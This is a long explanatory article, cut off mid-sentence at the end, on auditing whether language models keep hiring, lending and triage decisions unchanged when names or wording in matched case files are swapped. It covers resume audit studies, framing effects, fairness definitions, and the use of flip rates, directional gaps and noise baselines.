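# Do language models give the same high-stakes decision when the same case is worded differently?

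## What the criterion asks and where it came from

Framing invariance requires that a decision stay the same when a case changes only in ways that should not matter. Economists and psychologists developed its main ideas while studying people. Researchers now apply it to large language models because these models have begun to screen job applicants, underwrite loans and rank patients.

A loan application might list an applicant named Greg Baker, an income of $58,000, monthly debts of $900 and a request for $15,000, along with a note that 8% of borrowers with this profile default. A second version changes only the applicant's name, to Jamal Jones. A third keeps the original name but replaces the default rate with the equivalent repayment rate, 92%. Each altered version forms a matched pair with the original, which means the two describe the same case and differ only in the feature being tested.

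Suppose the lender's model approves the first file and refuses the second, although nothing that bears on repayment has changed. The name is an identity cue, a detail that suggests race, gender, age or background. If the same thing happens across many files, the lender is treating people differently by race. Approving the first file and refusing the third would be a different fault. It might not disadvantage any group, but the decision would depend on how a percentage was phrased (gain-loss framing). If the income had dropped to $28,000, a refusal might be right.

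### How a language model turns a file into a decision

A language model decides by continuing a text. The user supplies a prompt containing the instructions and the case file, and the model computes a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used nearly the simplest possible setup. A standing instruction, called the system prompt, told the model to act as a hiring manager. A second message gave the job posting and one candidate's profile, and the model had to answer with one word, yes or no.

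Software then divides each score by a number called the sampling temperature, turns the results into probabilities, and draws a word. The temperature sets how much chance affects the draw. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between candidate words, and at zero the software instead takes the top-scoring word. Gao and colleagues chose zero so that chance would play no part in the answers.

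Suppose, for example, that in a borderline file "approve" scores 0.2 above "deny" for Greg Baker, and that the model could choose no other word. It approves in about 55% of runs at temperature 1 and in all of them at temperature zero. If the other name shifts the scores by 0.3 toward "deny", then "deny" leads by 0.1. The approval rate falls to about 48% at temperature 1, a change that would take many runs to detect, and from 100% to 0% at temperature zero.

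A name can shift the scores because the model processes it in the same calculation as income and every other word in the prompt, and because names and turns of phrase are associated with many other things in the text the model learned from. Even trivial edits can matter. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, changed only punctuation or a single synonym in 300 pairs of case descriptions, with the temperature below 0.1, and about 5% of the decisions changed.

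### The criterion as an equation

Basu and Chakraborty also write the requirement down formally. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, it reads:

f(x) = f(T(x)) for every permitted change T

Here x is the case file, and f(x) is the decision on it. The decision procedure f consists of the model, its instructions and its settings. T is an edit, such as replacing "8% default" with "92% repay", and T(x) is the edited file. At temperatures above zero, f(x) is a probability of approval rather than a fixed answer, and that probability must be the same for x and T(x).

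The criterion depends mostly on which edits count as "permitted". Basu and Chakraborty divide a file into features that are relevant to the decision (qualifications, evidence, the facts of the case) and features that are not (name, race, the source of a credential, phrasing), and they allow edits only to the irrelevant ones. The equation doesn't specify how to tell relevant features from irrelevant ones. A single changed decision is enough to violate it, so testers report how often it fails.

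The criterion can be applied without knowing the right answer. We can't know whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid, but we can check whether two answers differ. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took this approach from software engineering, where testers who don't know what a program should output can still check how two of its outputs relate. One of their invariance tests swapped people's names in messages to airlines and checked whether a model still gave each message the same sentiment label. Five models failed between 2.4% and 15.1% of these tests.

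The same feature makes the criterion weak on its own. A model that approves everybody satisfies it, and so does one that gets every file wrong however the file is worded. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore pair it with a second kind of test, in which an edit should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message should not make the model rate it as more positive. For the lender, doubling an applicant's debts should never turn a refusal into an approval.

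### Audits of human employers

The method of changing a name and comparing the outcomes comes from labor economics. Researchers cannot determine from survey data whether employers treat Black and White applicants differently, because employers see things about applicants that researchers don't. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided this problem by creating the applications themselves. They altered real resumes from job sites, sorted them into higher and lower quality, and answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually sending four resumes to each. They randomly assigned each resume a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, or a Black-sounding one, such as Lakisha Washington.

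The two economists picked the names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively Black names in the records, but they failed this check because many people did not hear them that way.

Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 resumes with White names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names. The directional gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favorable decisions, was 3.2 percentage points. An applicant with a Black name would have needed about eight more years of experience to close that gap.

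When the same data are counted by advertisement, about 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, though mostly by calling nobody. Another 8.4% favored the White names and 3.5% favored the Black ones, so these differences partly cancel in the overall gap. Some of them must be due to chance, since the resumes sent to any one employer differed in more than the names.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, for up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1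 percentage points.

Companies varied considerably around that average. The fifth of companies with the worst records accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero, but some companies clearly favored men and others favored women, and the standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points. An auditor who looked only at the average would have concluded that a name's gender made no difference.

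Both experiments changed names, which are only a signal of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that some employers may not have noticed the signal, and that Black applicants with less distinctive names may fare differently. Language model audits that use this method have the same limitation.

### The disease problem

The part of the criterion about wording comes from the psychology of choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving none. In this group, 72% chose the first program and 28% chose the second.

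Another group of 155 read about the same two programs, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. The other had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain program, and 78% chose the gamble. But if 400 of 600 people die, 200 live, so the two groups faced the same choice.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the wording can reverse their preference by changing that point. They also propose that each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer the sure option when outcomes are described as lives saved. Losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so they prefer the gamble when outcomes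 are described as deaths.

Such answers violate a principle that Tversky and Kahneman (1986) later named invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They rank it among the most basic assumptions of the theory of rational choice, one that even critics of the theory's other assumptions accept. They consider two descriptions equivalent if the person deciding would, on reflection, regard them as descriptions of the same problem.

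Expertise does not seem to reduce the effect of wording. The same paper reports a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was preferred by 18% of people when the figures were given as survival rates, and by 44% when the same figures were given as death rates. The effect was at least as large among experienced physicians as among patients. Tversky and Kahneman note that people could protect themselves by converting every description to one standard form before choosing, but that they don't do this on their own. A lender, for example, could restate every chance of repayment as a default rate before anyone reads the file.

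Both lines of research compared groups of people, and no one judged the same case twice. An employer who received one resume under two names would suspect a test, and a student who read both versions of the disease problem together might well notice that they were equivalent. A language model can judge each version in a fresh session, with no memory of the other, so a tester can compare its decisions on a single pair.

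### Neighboring definitions of fairness

A changed name in a file looks like an answer to the question "what if this applicant had been of another race?" It answers something narrower. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, took up the larger question. Under their definition a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had a protected attribute, such as race, been different, in a causal model of the data:

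P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, X is everything else on record, Ŷ is the prediction, and U stands for unobserved background factors, such as talent or luck. The arrow means "set to". To compute the right-hand side, an analyst infers U from the record, sets A to the other value, a′, and then recomputes everything that A influences.

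Swapping words leaves out the last step. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a qualified person whom a prejudiced employer refuses to hire. Being out of work makes this person more likely to default on a loan. If the person had been of another race, the employer would have hired them, and the loan file would show a steady job. Changing the name in the actual file leaves the unemployment in place. A model that refuses the loan under both names therefore passes the swap test, although the refusal may trace back to race.

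The opposite can also happen, as in another of their examples. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If an insurer sets premiums by color alone, editing race in the file changes nothing, but the insurer still overcharges that group. A linear formula that uses both color and race can subtract the part of the preference associated with race and leave only the aggressiveness. That formula is counterfactually fair, but editing race alone while leaving the red car in place changes the premium, so neither test implies the other.

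In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) ask the narrower question of whether scores change when identity words in a sentence are swapped. They require the scores to stay within a set margin of each other. A program for spotting abusive comments failed this test, rating "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Garg and colleagues stress that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity. This avoids the objection, raised by Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, that race may not be something one can switch while holding a person fixed.

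Group fairness compares rates across whole populations. Its simplest form, demographic parity, requires the same approval rate for each group. Equality of opportunity requires the same approval rate among those who would repay. Framing invariance guarantees neither. If 60% of one group and 40% of another clear an income threshold, and the model approves exactly those people, changing an applicant's name will not alter any decision, but the approval rates will still be 20 points apart. Equal rates can also hide bad treatment of individuals. A lender might meet its quota for one group by picking the wrong people from it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists this practice among the abuses that parity fails to prevent.

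Researchers disagree about how far counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that one that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. This dispute is about the causal definition. It doesn't affect the swap test, which differs from parity because the income threshold passes it with unequal rates.

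The criterion most closely resembles individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Dwork and colleagues state this principle as an inequality, D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y). Here x and y are two people, M gives each person's chances of each outcome, D measures how far apart those chances are, and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. If one applicant has an 80% chance of approval and another has a 75% chance, they must differ by at least 0.05 in creditworthiness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Somebody has to supply that scale, and Dwork and colleagues consider justifying it one of the hardest parts of their approach.

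Framing invariance covers only the case where the distance is zero, because x and T(x) describe the same applicant. Two different applicants with incomes of $58,000 and $57,900 could get opposite answers without violating it. Because the distance is always zero, the tester needs no scale of creditworthiness, only a list of edits that change nothing relevant to the loan.

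## Deciding which versions of a case are equivalent

Before a test can run, someone has to list the edits that should not change the decision. If the tester wrongly treats two files as equivalent, a model that responds correctly to the difference will fail. If the tester leaves out an irrelevant edit, a model can refuse a case because of that edit and still pass. Scholars have objected even to changing a name or restating a percentage, which look like the safest edits to include.

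### Is race something one can switch?

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that the usual reading of a resume audit depends on a mistaken idea of race. On that reading, two applicants are identical except for race, so race must cause any difference in their treatment. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, goes around New York in white makeup. A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. He is the same man under the makeup, which is what an audit seems to require.

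Older objections to treating race as a cause were practical. Many statisticians count something as a cause only if an experimenter could in principle do it to somebody, and nobody can change a driver's race at a traffic stop. Kohler-Hausmann thinks the real problem is conceptual. On the view that most academics and judges say they hold, race is a social position created by slavery, segregation, immigration law and unequal schooling, rather than a bodily trait like freckles. An analyst who removes all of that to isolate "race alone" has only skin color or a name left. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking how being Germany rather than Uruguay affects a country, apart from its history, language and institutions. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) extend the argument to sex. They argue that many of the things causal models treat as effects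 of sex are part of what makes it a social category.

Kasirzadeh and Smart apply the argument to machine learning by asking which theory of race would allow someone to switch a person's race and change nothing else. If races don't exist, there is nothing to switch, and if society constructs race, it can't vary separately from the power relations that define it. The switch is possible only if race is a set of biological traits, a theory Kasirzadeh and Smart consider scientifically outdated. If they are right, few people should accept the only theory that gives "the same person with another race" a clear meaning.

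The difficulty also arises in the mathematics of counterfactual fairness. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) examines a model of law school admissions that Kusner and colleagues used as an example. Models of this type treat an applicant's sex as if it were assigned at random, like the drug or placebo in a clinical trial. They therefore imply that the men who applied, had they been born women, would have looked on average like the women who applied. But some of these men might never have taken the entrance exam if they had been women. Most men at college in the 1950s, for example, would probably not have gone to college had they been women.

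Fawkes and colleagues also imagine an applicant whose disability halves the time they have to study, but whose grades are still good enough to apply. Without the disability, they would probably have been an exceptional candidate. But the model compares them with an average candidate who has no disability, so it gives them no credit for the obstacle.

That criticism doesn't apply to a tester who edits only a name, because the tester never calculates what the applicant's life would have been. But Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies if the tester then describes the result as the effect of race.

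### What a changed cue can test

One reply is to make a narrower claim. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose treating race as a composite of many elements, such as name, neighborhood and dialect, some of which a researcher can change separately. In a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, they describe what an experiment varies as a signal about race.

This suits tests of language models because the tester knows exactly which words changed. The tester needs no theory of what race is to report that a lender's model approved Greg Baker and refused Jamal Jones on the same finances.

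In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that changing a defendant's race in a case file also changes how a reader interprets the rest of the file. In their example, a prosecutor who believes that Black people run a higher lifetime risk of arrest will find a record with no prior arrests more surprising for a Black defendant than for a White one. If a researcher tries to make the two cases more alike by placing both arrests in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the White defendant looks out of place. Making the files match in one respect makes them differ in another, so someone has to choose which respects should match. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann regard this as a moral choice that can't be settled by statistical methods.

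Resumes raise the same problem. Kohler-Hausmann points out that an employer who knows how unequal American schools are may treat the same high school diploma as weaker evidence when the applicant is Black. Giving the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly White school would introduce other assumptions.

Kohler-Hausmann still calls audits important and valuable. On this account, a resume audit is persuasive because readers already believe that people with those resumes deserve the same response. So an employer who gives a diploma less weight after seeing the applicant's name is doing what the audit was meant to detect.

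A gap in the other direction is harder to judge. A model might favor the Black applicant because the same record probably took more effort to achieve. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that nobody can call such a gap discrimination without first deciding what fair treatment requires, given what race is. A tester who treats a change of name as irrelevant has already made that decision, because any resulting difference in the model's output counts as a failure, whichever applicant it favors. That position is defensible, and many employers would choose it, but the tester should state it openly.

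Another reply is to avoid imagining a change of race, which counterfactual fairness requires. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) use backtracking counterfactuals. They keep the person's race and the causal rules fixed, suppose a different outcome, and work out which starting conditions could have led to it. For a rejected applicant, this means working out what, other than race, would have had to be different about the applicant for the employer to make an offer.

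Their example is an employer who hires anyone from the majority group, and hires people from the minority only if their qualification score is above a threshold. Half of each group scores above it. Now suppose that an applicant gets an offer. If the applicant belongs to the majority, the score could be anything, and half of the possibilities lie below the threshold. If the applicant belongs to the minority, none do. Bynum and colleagues' test for groups requires these possibilities to be the same:

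P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y, G = g) = P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y, G = g′)

S\* stands for what a person could change, here the qualification score. Ŷ\* = y is the supposed outcome, and g and g′ are the two groups. The employer fails because minority applicants have fewer ways to get the job.

A lender could use the same idea without the full formal method. It would keep every applicant's name unchanged, raise the income in each refused file until the model approved it, and compare the required increases across groups. Differences in the applicants' other circumstances would still complicate the comparison. The method also doesn't settle what is relevant. Bynum and colleagues note that a qualification score may partly measure access to resources, and someone has to judge whether it does. Changing a name takes less work and is easier to interpret, so it remains the better first test for a fault in how the model processes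 a file.

### What else a name signals

A name can signal more than race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite experiments in which distinctively Black names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. First names are also clues to age, because they go in and out of fashion, and to how much schooling a person's parents had. When a lender's model approves Greg Baker and refuses Jamal Jones, it could be responding to race, class, age or some mixture.

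For the lender, the refusal is a fault in any of these cases. The file states the applicant's income, so a guess about class based on a name should not affect the decision. The distinction between the cases matters to anyone who wants to claim that the model discriminates by race, or to fix the model.

Testers limit the problem by using many names and checking what people take them to mean. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked language models for numerical advice, such as how much to offer for a used bicycle. They chose the 40 first names that respondents in earlier surveys had most consistently linked to one race, and gave them the surname Washington or Becker. They left out Denzel Washington because a model would associate that name with the actor. They ran each of 42 prompts 100 times with each name, collecting 168,000 answers, so they could check that a few odd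 names were not producing the gaps in advice.

A larger pool averages out the peculiarities of individual names, but not the traits they share. If most of the Black-sounding names also suggest a low income, the difference in decisions between the two pools still combines the effects of race and class. A tester can ask survey respondents what class, age and race each name suggests, then choose pools that differ only in race. Few names may meet this requirement, and those that do may be less typical of the group.

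In most of the situations that Salinas and colleagues tested, the gaps between names disappeared when the prompt included a useful number, such as the estimated value of the car for sale. Descriptive details, such as the car's make and year, had inconsistent effects and sometimes widened the gaps. A name probably matters more when the model has little else to base a number on. A test that uses case files with few facts may therefore overstate the gaps that would appear with detailed files, and a test that uses detailed files may understate the gaps that would appear with sparse ones.

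A control group of names can show which of two signals a model is responding to. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Elite surnames also tend to be rare, so a model might respond to their rarity instead. The study compared ten elite surnames with ten common ones and ten that were rare but not elite. When forced to guess the status of people with these surnames, seven of eight models clearly rated the elite names above the common ones, and all eight rated them above the rare ones, so rarity could not explain the association between elite surnames and status.

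However, when the same models scored matched profiles for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, five of the eight scored elite and common surnames practically equally. The differences were within a tenth of a standard deviation. Results for the other three models were imprecise or borderline, with no consistent advantage for the elite names. Each profile contained four clear pieces of evidence, which may have left little room for a surname to matter. Asking a model what a name suggests is a useful way to check that it recognizes the cue, but it can't replace testing the model's decisions.

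### Is "92% repay" the same information as "8% default"?

The two phrases are logically equivalent, but Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that logical equivalence alone does not make a changed decision irrational. They also require information equivalence, which means that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which phrase the speaker picked.

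Everyday descriptions often fail this requirement. People rate ground beef higher when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". The traditional explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe another explanation, in which "75% lean" suggests that ground beef is usually less lean than this, and "25% fat" suggests that it is usually less fatty. People who use this hint aren't making a mistake, because they have learned something about the usual product.

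A loan file could contain the same kind of hint. An officer used to default rates of 5% might write "8% default" as a warning, while one used to 12% might write "92% repay" as a recommendation. A model that had learned this pattern from human writing could reasonably treat "8% default" as worse news than "92% repay".

How far this excuses the model depends first on what the lender wants to know. If the rule is to approve anyone whose chance of default is below 10%, an applicant at 8% should be approved whatever the usual rate is. If the lender wants only the safest half of its applicants, the usual rate does matter, and the lender should state it in the file. The choice of phrase then adds little information.

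It also matters who chose the words. In a test, the tester assigns the phrase regardless of the borrower. In a working system, a software template usually does. The model's input may not include this fact, so an inference from the phrase could be reasonable and still produce a bad decision. The lender knows that the phrase carries no information about the borrower, and so has good reason to treat a changed decision as a fault in the system. It could state in the prompt that every file uses fixed wording, supply the usual default rate, and run the test again. If the decisions still changed, Sher and McKenzie's argument would no longer justify the changes.

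The excuse is even weaker when applicants write their own descriptions, because they have a motive to pick the flattering phrase. Leong (2018) reports that when speakers and listeners had competing interests in an experiment, speakers stopped choosing phrases according to what was normal, and listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from the choice of phrase. A model that is swayed by an applicant writing "92% repay" responds less sensibly than those listeners did.

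Wording is most likely to carry evidence when the person who chose it has relevant knowledge. If a nurse writes in a triage note that a treatment has a 10% death rate, rather than a 90% survival rate, the nurse may be expressing concern about this patient, and rewriting the note could remove that evidence. Incomplete descriptions can also be read in more than one way. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200. A careful tester would give both numbers in both versions and change only the order or emphasis.

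### When the answer should change

Some edits to race or gender change the facts that a decision depends on. Lower abdominal pain and faintness in a 28-year-old woman may mean a pregnancy outside the womb, which can cause fatal bleeding. The same symptoms in a man of the same age must have another cause. A triage model that gave both patients the same priority for the sake of consistency could miss an emergency.

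Medicine sometimes uses race as well. Kasirzadeh and Smart say that researchers consider this ethically acceptable in prostate cancer screening, though Kasirzadeh and Smart do not endorse it themselves. US constitutional law also allows some distinctions by sex. According to *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, the Virginia Military Institute may not use sex to judge whether someone has the will to succeed there, but it may set different training requirements for men and women. It remains unclear why the law permits some of these distinctions and forbids others.

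Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that tests whether models can distinguish questions where groups call for different answers from questions where they should be treated alike. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, used 1,819 of its multiple-choice questions comparing Black with White people or women with men. Each question concerns facts about occupations, differences that the law recognizes, or whether affirmative action is warranted in an occupation. Of these questions, 1,121 require a difference and 698 require equal treatment, so a model that always treated the groups alike would get only 38% right, even though it would pass every name swap. Demir and colleagues report accuracy on the two kinds separately so that high accuracy on one doesn't hide low accuracy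 on the other.

### Three labels, and six edits

Demir and colleagues also sorted their own matched pairs into three types. They built the pairs to train a model to ignore race and gender only where it should. A pair is invariant if both versions should get the same response, dependent if a correct response has to use the difference, and agnostic if either approach would be reasonable, as with advice before a blind date. Of the 2,582 pairs, 67% were invariant, 15% dependent and 18% agnostic.

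Under the labeling rules, a pair can be labeled dependent if one version is factually impossible, the correct answer has to list different people, the edit changes a health or risk assessment, or the request concerns a resource that differs between groups. A dependent label must name the specific content that should differ. Requests with a positive framing are labeled invariant by default, and undecided cases are labeled agnostic.

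The scheme was made for written answers about race and gender, but it also applies to decisions and to changes in wording. Here is one way to apply it to six edits.

| Edit | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring: "Emily Walsh" becomes "Lakisha Washington" on an accountant's resume | Invariant | Neither name has any bearing on accounting |
| Hiring: "he" becomes "she" in a resume with a two-year break for child care | Invariant | Mothers and fathers should bear the same cost, if any, for the same break |
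| Lending: "8% default" becomes "92% repay" in a file that also gives the lender's usual default rate | Invariant | The risk is the same, and the phrase adds nothing to the stated rates |
| Lending: the owner becomes a man in an application to a program for businesses owned by women | Dependent | The edit removes the applicant's eligibility |
| Triage: "woman" becomes "man" for a 28-year-old with lower abdominal pain and faintness | Dependent | Only the first version could involve a dangerous pregnancy |
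| Triage: "Black" becomes "White" for a 50-year-old man whom a clinic is ranking for prostate screening | Agnostic | Clinicians may disagree about whether race should affect the ranking |

Calling the child care pair invariant means assuming that employers should read the same break the same way for a mother and a father. They may well read it differently, as Kohler-Hausmann would predict. The prostate example could move to "dependent" if the clinic's doctors agreed that race changes the estimate of risk, since that is one of Demir and colleagues' four grounds. Others would object that race is a crude substitute for family history.

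The abdominal pain example shows why the label should apply to a pair of files rather than to a feature such as sex. A list that labels sex "relevant" or "irrelevant" to triage will be wrong for many patients. Changing the patient's sex would be irrelevant for a sprained wrist, for example. In the abdominal pain case, a negative pregnancy test in the first file would remove most of the stated reason for treating sex as relevant, although other conditions that affect only women would remain possible.

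Dependent pairs still need a test. The tester should write down beforehand which way the decision should change, such as higher priority for the woman with abdominal pain, and then check that it does. A model that gave her lower priority would have used the difference wrongly.

### Who decides, and how to record disagreement

Demir and colleagues developed their labeling policy with domain experts and then had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, apply it. They acknowledge that the labels express contestable moral claims. To avoid presenting the labels as the truth, they released the pairs without their scoring rules or the division of the dataset. An organization that has to act on the results can't stay neutral about the labels, and it needs a procedure that other people can check.

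The lender, for example, could first write down what may legitimately affect a loan, before anyone sees the model's answers. Whoever is responsible for its credit policy should sign this statement. A loan officer, a lawyer and people from the groups whose names appear in the test should then label each pair independently. At a hospital, a triage nurse and a doctor would take the loan officer's place. Developers can explain what input the model receives, but they shouldn't make the final decision because they have an interest in a good score. The model under test shouldn't label its own pairs either.

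Testers should justify each label in a sentence. For an identity cue, they should state what the cue is meant to signal, how they checked this, and what else it might suggest. For a change of wording, they should state who would normally have chosen the words and whether the file includes the usual rate. Kasirzadeh and Smart offer a longer set of questions, including what the testers take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and why they kept everything else in the file fixed.

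When labels conflict, the panel can discuss the reasons and vote again, but the original labels and the arguments for them should stay on record. Pairs still in dispute are labeled agnostic. The lender reports these pairs separately, because dropping them would hide how much the result depends on the panel.

Suppose the panel reviews 200 pairs and agrees that 150 are invariant and 20 are dependent, but remains split on 30. The model changes its decision on 9 of the 150 invariant pairs, or 6%. It also changes its decision on 12 of the 30 disputed pairs, so counting all of those as invariant would raise the rate to 21 out of 180, or about 12%. The lender should publish both rates and the reasons for the split. It should also finalize the labels before the first run, so that nobody can move a pair into the disputed group after seeing the model change its decision on it.

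## Building matched pairs and counting changed decisions

Once the labels are final, the tester builds the pairs, runs the model on them and counts the decisions that change. The count is easy to misread because a language model may change its answer even when the file is unchanged, and because the total doesn't show which group the changes favored.

### Preparing the files

The tester first chooses between real and synthetic cases. Real files have the gaps and odd details found in the files a model will receive in use. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested emergency triage with complaints, vital signs and medications from the records of a Boston hospital. The records contained no names, so they added first names that suited each patient's recorded sex and race. Synthetic files are easier to control and to publish. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026)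 built 1,073 resumes from anonymized job histories and the US Department of Labor's standard task descriptions. But real resumes differ in style, sometimes in ways that correlate with race, and a synthetic set omits those differences.

Some of the cases should be borderline. If a model approves 98% of cases under one name, another name can't raise the approval rate by more than two percentage points.

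The edits must keep every sign of identity in a file consistent, so changing "Greg" to "Emily" also means changing the pronouns. In the triage audit, each swap changed the patient's gender and first name together, and the new name came from the same racial group so that race stayed fixed. Where possible, every case should appear under every name. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and triage and gave every profile the same 40 names, so no group could end up with stronger applications.

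A program that compares two texts can confirm that only the intended words differ. Someone should still read a sample, because the program won't detect problems such as a patient with an ovarian cyst being changed to "he". Young and Matthews left 22 of their 9,368 triage cases unpaired because of problems like this.

The test should use the same prompt and settings as the working system. The tester records the model version, the temperature and the company hosting the model, and keeps them fixed. Hosted models can still change without notice. If all the Greg Baker files ran on Monday and all the Jamal Jones files on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could look like racial bias. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends running the versions of the case in random order and recording the time of each run.

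Each version then runs several times, in a fresh session each time.

### The flip rate and the directional gap

A pair on which the model gives two different decisions is a flip. In a test of White-sounding and Black-sounding names, let b be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the White-named version, c the number in which it approves only the Black-named version, and n the number of all pairs. Then:

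flip rate = (b + c) / n

directional gap = (b − c) / n

The flip rate counts every changed decision, whichever name it favors. In the gap, flips in opposite directions cancel.

In their hiring audit, Gao and colleagues matched 6,006 job postings with four pairs of invented candidates each, for 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The decision flipped in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. The difference between the two counts is 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names.

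McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such a gap. It ignores the pairs that got the same decision twice, since they can't favor anybody. If names made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Among 1,396 tosses we would expect about 698 heads, give or take 19, and 953 is far outside that range. The statistic, in the form that Gao and colleagues used, is:

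χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance.

The same calculation for two other models in the audit shows how far the measures can separate.

| Model | Only White-named advanced | Only Black-named advanced | Flip rate | Directional gap | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.12 points for White names | 186 |
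| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | 3.01 points for Black names | 143 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | 0.16 points for Black names | 0.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has 3,643 flips and a larger gap in the opposite direction. Its statistic is still lower than GPT-3.5-turbo's because it has many more flips, and a gap of a given size counts for less as the number of flips grows. GPT-oss-120b, a later OpenAI model, flips twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo and has almost no gap. An auditor who looked only at the gap would pass the model, although more than one decision in nine changed with the name.

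A gap means one group gets fewer interviews or loans. If decisions flip without a gap, either individuals are getting arbitrary decisions or the model favors one group in some kinds of case and the other group in others. The tester can tell which by computing the gap separately for each job, loan type or complaint.

### How often the model disagrees with itself

Not all of GPT-oss-120b's flips should be attributed to names, because a model can also change its decision between runs of the same text. Suppose a model approves a certain file in 90% of runs, at random. Over two runs of the same text, it has a 9% chance of approving and then refusing (0.9 × 0.1), and a 9% chance of refusing and then approving, so the two decisions differ 18% of the time. A tester who changed the name between the two runs would also find 18% if the name had no effect.

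This rate is the noise baseline. For a file with approval probability p, it is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p is one half. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured it by running 16 invented patient cases ten times each through a medical assistant built on a language model. Ten runs give 45 pairs to compare, so if a case gets nine approvals and one refusal, the decisions differ in 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%. Their main model gave different decisions in 8.7% of comparisons overall. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the baseline ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models had the lowest and highest rates. Testers therefore need to measure the baseline separately for each model and each type of decision.

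Sometimes the effect being tested is much larger than the drift between identical runs. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reran its triage questions unchanged and found an average drift of 1.1 points, while the influences it tested moved the answers by 15 points.

Smaller effects are harder to see in a flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no decision

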